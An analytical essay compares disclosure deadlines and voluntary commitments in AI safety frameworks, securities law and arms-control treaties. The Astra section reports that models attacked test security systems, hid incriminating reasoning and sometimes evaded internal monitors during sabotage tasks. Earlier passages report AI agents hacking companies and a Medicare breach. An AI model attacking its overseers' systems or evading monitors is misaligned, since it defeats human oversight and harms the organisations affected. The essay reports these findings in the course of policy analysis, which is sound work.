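The Medicare breach took place on June 18, 2026. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, and EconoTimes report that OpenAI discovered it in August and told Services Australia on September 10, using a general email address. That was 84 days after the breach and, according to Fischer and Presta, a month after OpenAI discovered it.

SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the law had covered the breach, it would not have limited the delay before discovery. A developer that monitors its agents badly discovers incidents later, so its reporting deadline also falls later. The month-long delay after discovery would have exceeded both the 15-day and the 72-hour limits.

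"Discovery" can be unclear too. An engineer may notice a strange connection in a log weeks before an investigation establishes what the model did. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for both the access and the response. The first version of the RAISE Act dealt with this problem by also starting the reporting period when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

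Emails and texts show delays inside the Australian government as well as at OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Google was no quicker to go public. It waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

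### Investors who pass 5 percent

American securities law has a much longer record of disputes over what triggers a reporting deadline and what people may do before it arrives. Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968 because investors could buy control of a public company before other shareholders knew. The act added section 13(d) to the Securities Exchange Act. Under that section, investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares must disclose the stake, the source of the money and their plans. Until 2024, they had ten days after crossing the threshold to file this disclosure, called a Schedule 13D.

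The law counts "beneficial ownership", which means the power to vote shares or to decide whether to sell them. Someone may therefore have to file even if their name is not on the share register, whereas the old count of holders that Facebook's investors faced used the names on the register. A right to acquire shares within 60 days also counts. An anti-avoidance rule covers anyone who uses a contract or other arrangement to avoid beneficial ownership as part of a plan to evade the reporting duty.

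### CSX and the cash-settled swaps

A cash-settled swap lets an investor gain or lose as if it owned shares, without owning any. Suppose a fund enters a swap with a bank on a million shares at $40. If the price rises to $50, the bank pays the fund $10 million, and if it falls to $30, the fund pays the bank the same amount. The fund also pays the bank interest and receives the equivalent of any dividends. The bank usually buys a million shares to protect itself against a rise.

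The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, used such swaps in 2006 and 2007 to build a large position in CSX, an American railroad whose management it wanted to change. It spread the swaps among eight banks so that no bank would have to buy more than 5 percent of CSX and disclose it. In December 2007, TCI and another fund, 3G Capital, disclosed that they were acting as a group. Together they owned 8.3 percent of CSX and had swaps on roughly another 12 percent. TCI itself owned less than 5 percent, so whether it should have filed earlier depended on the swaps and on when the group had formed.

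CSX sued TCI (*CSX v. Children's Investment Fund*), which argued that it had no right to vote or buy the banks' shares. The SEC's staff agreed in general, telling the court that an ordinary cash-settled swap does not make its holder a beneficial owner. CSX answered that TCI knew the banks would buy matching shares, and could expect to get those shares, or influence how the banks voted them, when it needed to.

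In June 2008, the trial judge ruled against the funds without deciding whether swaps confer beneficial ownership in general. He found that TCI had used the swaps as part of a plan to evade the reporting duty, so the anti-avoidance rule applied. He also found that the two funds had formed a group about ten months before they disclosed it. But he concluded he could not stop them from voting the shares they had bought in the meantime, so he only barred future violations. The funds' candidates won four of the 12 seats on CSX's board that summer.

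On appeal in 2011, the judges could not agree about the swaps, and they sent the group question back for more findings. The trial court had applied the anti-avoidance rule to TCI, but too late to change the outcome at CSX. The appeal left other investors without a clear answer about when a swap would count as a stake.

### J.C. Penney and the ten-day window

An ordinary buyer could also buy a lot of stock within the ten days without relying on any doubt about swaps. In 2010, Bill Ackman's hedge fund, Pershing Square, and the property company Vornado were both building stakes in the department store chain J.C. Penney. On October 8, they disclosed stakes of 16.5 percent and 9.9 percent, more than a quarter of the company between them. Both later received board seats.

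The law required them to file within ten days of passing 5 percent, but in the meantime they could lawfully keep buying shares from people who did not know why the price was rising. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that often defends companies against such investors, cited the case when it asked the SEC in 2011 to shorten the deadline to one business day.

J.C. Penney was unusual. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues studied about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds from 1994 to 2007 and found that the median stake at disclosure was 6.3 percent. Most funds went only slightly past the threshold, perhaps because buying more would have raised the price or because they had no more money to invest.

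### The 2023 changes and the defence of the old window

In 2010, Congress gave the SEC authority to shorten the window, but the agency did not do so until October 2023. An initial Schedule 13D is now due within five business days, and an amendment is due within two business days of a material change rather than "promptly". The new deadlines took effect in February 2024.

The reduction is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule counted weekends. An investor who crossed 5 percent on a Monday used to have until Thursday of the following week, which was eight more trading days. The same investor now has until the following Monday, which is five trading days, and can still keep buying during that time.

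The SEC had also proposed to count some cash-settled derivatives, other than swaps, as ownership when an investor held them to change or influence control of a company. It dropped that proposal and instead issued guidance that such derivatives count only if they give the investor voting or selling power or a right to acquire shares within 60 days, or if they are part of a plan to evade the reporting duty. It already treated swaps this way. An investor who files a Schedule 13D must describe any cash-settled swaps in it, but holding them does not usually trigger the filing.

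Defenders of the ten-day window, including Bebchuk, argued that it rewarded investors for finding badly run companies and trying to improve them. In an invented example, an investor thinks a $12 million campaign has a 50 percent chance of raising the value of a $4 billion company by 10 percent, or $400 million. The expected gain for all shareholders together is $200 million. An investor with 5 percent of the shares can expect $10 million of that, which is less than the campaign costs. An investor who can reach 10 percent before the price reacts can expect $20 million, so the campaign goes ahead and the other shareholders benefit too.

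The investor's extra $10 million comes from people who sold the second 5 percent without knowing about the plan. People mainly disagree about whether better-run companies make that loss to the sellers fair. A shorter reporting window protects sellers but might lead to fewer campaigns.

AI developers have no similar argument for waiting, because delaying an incident report does not fund anything that benefits the public. Their better reasons for waiting are that an early report may be wrong or help attackers exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it. SB 53 largely addresses both concerns, since it lets developers amend their reports and exempts the reports from California's public records law.

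## Pause promises: what stopping requires and how the promise can be rewritten

A promise to pause has to specify which work stops and what allows it to restart. A company that makes the promise voluntarily can rewrite it, even when keeping it is about to become expensive. OpenAI's Astra model put one such promise to the test in August 2026. Anthropic made its own pause promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026.

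### "Halt further development"

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards and controls but not to implement them, so the company would not have to stop if it had specified them in advance.

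Another, more demanding passage of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development" for any Critical model. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI must stop until it has written the standards, and may then continue only under safeguards that meet them. This is probably the best reading, because requiring working safeguards would be pointless if OpenAI could resume as soon as it had written the standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also took the framework to require slower development until the right safeguards were in place.

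Neither passage defines "development". The word could cover everything OpenAI does with the model, including safety tests, or only training that makes the model more capable. Stopping the safety tests would defeat the purpose of the pause, because OpenAI needs them to show that its safeguards work. But if some work may continue, someone at OpenAI has to decide which work is allowed.

### What stopped and what continued

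OpenAI began restricting its research before it reached any conclusion about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face hack, it stopped workloads in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.

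On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, which was not one of the models involved in the hack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rest of the record comes from that post, the August 18 post on pacing, and two OpenAI posts from September, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

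| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face hack | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | A limited, more secure way of running code |
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Other Astra work, under monitoring |
| August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and a "significant number" of Astra workloads | Some Astra training and evaluation |
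| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| September 1 | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release, as OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Advanced cybersecurity uses, for most customers | Release of GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause may have had little to do with the instruction to halt. In August, OpenAI linked the pause to both the hack and the Astra finding, but in September it said the pause covered two weeks after the hack. The pause may therefore have begun, or even ended, before OpenAI doubted Astra's rating.

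The longest documented hold did not directly delay the September product much either. OpenAI said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. The version released on September 3 came out 27 days after the first announcement.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The answer depends on what had to stop and on what had to happen before it could restart.

| What the framework might require | Did OpenAI do it? |
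|---|---|
| Stop all work on Astra until OpenAI has written the Critical standards | Only if the standards were ready by August 7, because some Astra work continued |
| Stop all work on Astra until the safeguards are in place | No |
| Stop each workload until it meets the standards | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

On August 7, OpenAI listed controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. This list is a rough specification, but OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the hack. It is unclear how far it had got in defining them by August 7.

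Checking one workload at a time is a sensible way to run a pause, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. But it requires much less than the words "halt further development" suggest. A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected Astra's training to stop.

OpenAI could also argue that the instruction applied only once Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In August the company had not ruled this out, but it did not rate the model Critical until September 1, four days after it restarted the large run. By then it believed its safeguards were sufficient. On this view, the August measures were precautions that went beyond the promise.

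That defence works for the instruction to halt, but not for the duty to have safeguards, because OpenAI's framework also requires additional ones during the development of models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. Those models surely included Astra by August 7. If a halt begins only with a formal rating, a company that assesses its model slowly can finish most of the work before it has to stop. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it disclosed its doubts within a day.

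The critics who thought the models in the Hugging Face hack were already Critical would say the duty began in July. OpenAI replied indirectly in its August 7 post, saying it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not separately discuss the stronger unreleased model that took part in the hack.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as the fulfilment of an old promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered. Staff who received a serious alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

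There is also some evidence that the released model, Astra, was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running research projects, so the pause may have contributed little.

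It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model because it judged the combined protections good enough, and its framework leaves that judgment to the company's leadership.

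### The framework's delayed rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. This was its answer to the missing standards for that level, but it did not promise to make the update.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then, OpenAI had already concluded that Astra might be Critical. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The update did not come in time for Astra's rating in September, so OpenAI still used the definition of Critical from the 2025 version.

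On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would reverse the default, because training would need a justification every time, even if nobody had rated the model Critical. But OpenAI called the most rigorous form of this documentation an aspiration, and a company can always write a thin justification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring at successive stages from training to release.

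### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company presented it as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though not all promised to pause.

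Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it promised to also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

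Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy over the same period. Its changelog, reproduced in Anthropic's current policy, records two of these changes:

- In October 2024, a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help became a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.
- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of capability by the time it had developed models at the level below.

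Anthropic also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and explained that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The breach was trivial and the explanation is reasonable, but doubling the interval after missing a deadline suggests that the company might also loosen a more important promise if it proved difficult to keep.

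In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from its security standard. The policy then in force let Anthropic deploy or even store a model above the relevant threshold only if it had the required ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment, which Anthropic called "a minor revision", therefore reduced what it had to do to avoid a pause.

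Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were unlikely to rely on such insiders. It also explained that its worry about automated research was that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, which better protection against theft would not prevent. The changelog does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pause. But the case shows that a company can make a pause less likely without rewording its pause promise, by changing the standard the promise refers to.

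### Version 3.0 and Anthropic's reasons

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed the promise to pause. Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

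Anthropic's other reason was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Readers might then get a falsely reassuring picture of the risk. As with the invented example of developers that shrink their models to avoid a duty, the company can avoid the duty, but here it does so by judging the model differently.

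Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier illustrates the incentive. Under the old policy, if a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed both the threshold and the duty to publish.

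Anthropic acted despite its doubts, though the timing looks bad. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports on all of Anthropic's public models, but it dropped the obligation to show that the risk was acceptable.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2024 for an escape clause about competitors, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was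 binding.

### The charge of broken faith

Karnofsky's concession is close to the critics' complaint. According to Williams and Freund, some people lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the promise was stronger than it was and did not correct them. Others dispute Karnofsky's account and think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

The text supports both sides to some extent. The 2024 escape clause covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which is very similar to the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. But Anthropic did not invoke the clause, and by its own account the situation had not arisen. It changed the policy in advance because it expected to need release from the promise. Anthropic was entitled to change a voluntary policy and announced the change openly, so the change was neither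 evasion nor an open breach. People who relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it still have a fair grievance.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI but were writing for themselves, first reacted negatively and then became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three realistic choices once it had decided that pausing alone would be harmful:

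- It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. It would then have a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if that was untrue.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

They preferred the last because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not follow. They also valued the public roadmap of safety goals and the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

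Their objections are still substantial. The public promise to pause had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff. It is "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

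The argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. Those who make it thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy, but they were guessing, and the promise might have made a pause more likely by making it embarrassing not to pause.

### What the current policy still promises

In version 3.4, the current text, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, regardless of what its competitors do. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If a major part of its case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

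Stronger protections, such as security that could stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

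An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains what remains of the pause promise. Both parts concern "highly capable" models, the ones that cross its threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
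| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it at least matches their protections |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

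The last row is an inference from the others, and it is probably the most realistic case. Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models to be sure of its lead, and a single careless or secretive company could keep it from finding that "all" competitors are safe. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

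### A delay that no promise required

In August, while OpenAI was holding back parts of Astra's development, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company could extend the delay if unsatisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

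Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. No published threshold required it either. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from teams that build models to safety and security work. It would try a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

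OpenAI had an instruction to halt but continued some of its work on Astra, while Anthropic delayed a whole training run after giving up its promise to pause. This weakens the view that the written promise matters most. But a voluntary delay is easier to abandon, because there is no stated condition that Anthropic must meet before it resumes. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious cost, though they might have viewed a year-long delay very differently.

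Anthropic has consistently said that acting alone has limits. In June it argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, and that a useful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap set that date as the deadline for a policy framework on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

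### Clauses about what rivals do

In the Astra case, OpenAI did not have to use the clause in its framework that corresponds to Anthropic's old footnote. The two clauses differ in how careless a rival must be and in what the company must do before it relaxes its safeguards.

| Policy | What a rival must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions | An extreme emergency, in which AI would help with defence |
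| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Also press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

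OpenAI's version is the more carefully limited of the two that respond to ordinary competition. It requires the company to remain safer than the rival and share information to prove it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's public summary, is slightly narrower than the clause itself, because it refers only to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers a rival that develops one.

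A less noticeable passage lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account without meeting these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it may consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk that other companies' models already create. The reasoning is sound, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. However, OpenAI could then judge weaker safeguards sufficient without announcing an adjustment.

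### How two promises can loosen each other

When two companies have a clause of this kind, each one's reduction can justify the other's next reduction, although the clause seems harmless when only one company has it.

Suppose two companies, Elm and Fir, both start with safeguards rated at 100 points. Each has promised to lower its safeguards only in response to weaker ones at the other, and always to stay 5 points above its rival. But neither can see everything the other does, so each estimates its rival's safeguards at only 80 percent of their real strength.

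| Step | What the company believes about its rival | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|
| Elm reviews Fir | 80 | 85 |
| Fir reviews Elm | 68 | 73 |
| Elm reviews Fir | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Fir reviews Elm | 50.7 | 55.7 |

Both companies sincerely believe at every step that they are the safer one. If they continue, both approach 25 points, a quarter of what they promised. In general, if each company credits its rival with a share *c* of its real safeguards and keeps a margin *m*, they settle at

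*m* / (1 − *c*)

which here is 5 / 0.2, or 25. Doubling the margin to 10 points would only raise this to 50. If each company could instead see 95 percent of the other's safeguards, the formula would give 100, and neither would have a reason to start.

OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously should therefore help, as long as OpenAI does not assume that safeguards it cannot see are missing. Its promise to share information also makes it easier for a rival with a similar clause to judge OpenAI correctly. But better information does not help against a third company that has no safeguards. If the clause lets Elm and Fir respond to any rival, both could drop to 5 points even if neither makes a mistake.

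Anthropic's 2024 wording also covered rivals that were only "on track" to pass a threshold. Two companies with that clause could each cite the other's plans and relax their safeguards before either had built a model that passed the threshold.

The newer approach, in which a company promises to delay only when its rivals have strong safeguards, has the opposite weakness. If Elm and Fir both adopt it while their safeguards are weak, neither has to act first. Anthropic hopes that its example will encourage others to improve, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also induces its rivals to race by racing to build more powerful AI. If so, when a company cites its rivals' speed as a reason not to pause, that speed is partly a result of its own behavior.

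### Which document binds in law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a pause promise in such a framework could become a legal duty. But the act does not require them to make one, and Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a separate document for legal purposes.

Anthropic's policy leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework applies "relevant parts" of the company's approach to specific legal obligations, and that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

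It would be easy to conclude that the companies created these documents to keep their more ambitious promises out of court. A comparison with the voluntary policies gives a more innocent reason, since the law covers much smaller disasters:

| Text | Harm it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
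| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Risks such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems |

A company that relied only on its voluntary policy could therefore leave out risks that the law requires it to address. OpenAI's legal document also covers harmful manipulation, whereas the company removed persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

A pause promise is easier to enforce if the company repeats it in the framework it must legally follow. If OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework included the instruction to halt development, ignoring that instruction would break California law. If only the Preparedness Framework included it, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that this voluntary policy was also part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex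 on the Preparedness Framework, three months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone making the same complaint now would probably first have to argue that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so even a voluntary policy is partly subject to the law. A company that falsely told the public it had stopped training a dangerous model could be liable, wherever its promise to stop had appeared. Openly changing the promise would not be misleading, so this prohibition would not apply.

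Even a promise in the legal document would be fairly easy to change. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and its justification, which is longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first announcement about the model. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter about changes. The board must approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

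## Treaties: definitions, suspension and withdrawal clauses

Unlike a company with its own safety policy, a state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, but it can usually withdraw if it gives notice and, in many cases, reasons. Proposals for AI treaties take their withdrawal clauses from arms control, where states have found ways to shorten or avoid the waiting period before withdrawal takes effect.

### Why states want a way out

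Governments are more willing to sign a treaty if they can leave when circumstances change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this to be especially important for AI, because a state's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. A state that changes its mind and has no lawful way to leave may break the agreement.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless every party consents or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. A state can also invoke a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential reason for joining, and the change radically transforms the state's remaining obligations.

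A withdrawal clause replaces that argument with a procedure. The state announces that it is leaving, usually explains why, and waits. Meanwhile the other parties can negotiate, prepare to defend themselves or go to the UN Security Council.

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | None |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines | 6 months | Yes | No exit during an armed conflict |
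| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | No | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No | One state's notice ended the treaty for all |

### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, stating what those events are.

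The withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is deliberately vague. Negotiators took its phrase "extraordinary events" from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. An American and British draft of that treaty listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a test by a state outside it. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, explain that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to avoid any hint about China, so the three governments settled on the vaguer phrase. Bunn and Timerbaev helped negotiate the NPT, on the American and Soviet sides.

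*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) reports that the wording also suited Italy and West Germany, which wanted to be able to leave the NPT if NATO dissolved. American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause because they thought the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one. Soviet negotiators argued that every state could leave anyway, and worried that writing the right down might seem to limit it.

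The NPT introduced the duties to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. A withdrawing state still decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, but other governments can examine its explanation and respond.

### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to see additional sites. North Korea refused, and on March 12, 1993, it gave notice that it would withdraw. It cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and what it called the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

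According to the IAEA, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT on June 11, 1993, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States then froze its plutonium programme for nearly a decade. When that arrangement collapsed, North Korea announced on January 10, 2003, the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal (Atomic Archive, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*). North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

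The argument depends on whether the old notice was still alive.

| | If North Korea revived its 1993 notice | If it gave a new notice in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left to wait | One day | Three months |
| Reasons that count | The military exercise and the alleged bias of the inspectors | American hostility, including an alleged plan for a pre-emptive attack |
| Withdrawal takes effect | January 11, 2003 | April 10, 2003 |

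Article X does not mention suspending a notice, so it does not specify whether the waiting period restarts after a suspension. North Korea had told other governments that it regarded its notice as on hold, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994) that called the suspension a "provisional measure" dependent on continued talks with the United States.

The opposing argument is that the three-month notice period gives other states time to respond to the present situation, which a notice from ten years earlier cannot do. If North Korea were right, any party could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and then leave at any later time with a day's notice.

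Bunn and Timerbaev point out that because North Korea revived its old notice, it had to rely on the reasons given there, which they think were inadequate even in 1993. The United States and South Korea had held such exercises many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea's complaints about a pre-emptive attack were more serious, but they were not in the 1993 notice.

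*North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) is more favorable to North Korea on both points. Under Article X, withdrawal depends on what the leaving state has decided, not on whether its claims are true, and the treaty names nobody to judge its good faith. Kirgis agrees that North Korea broke the notice requirement. But the treaty words that requirement as a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so breaking it does not necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. Other states might only be able to claim compensation for harm from the short notice.

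North Korea probably owed a new three-month notice. By any count, three months had passed by April 10, 2003, so the question no longer mattered after that date unless its reasons for withdrawing were also invalid.

### How the other parties responded

In 1993, Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that hold the official texts of the NPT, said they "question whether" North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*, 1993). According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, the Security Council called on North Korea to admit inspectors but did not order it to, because China objected to anything stronger.

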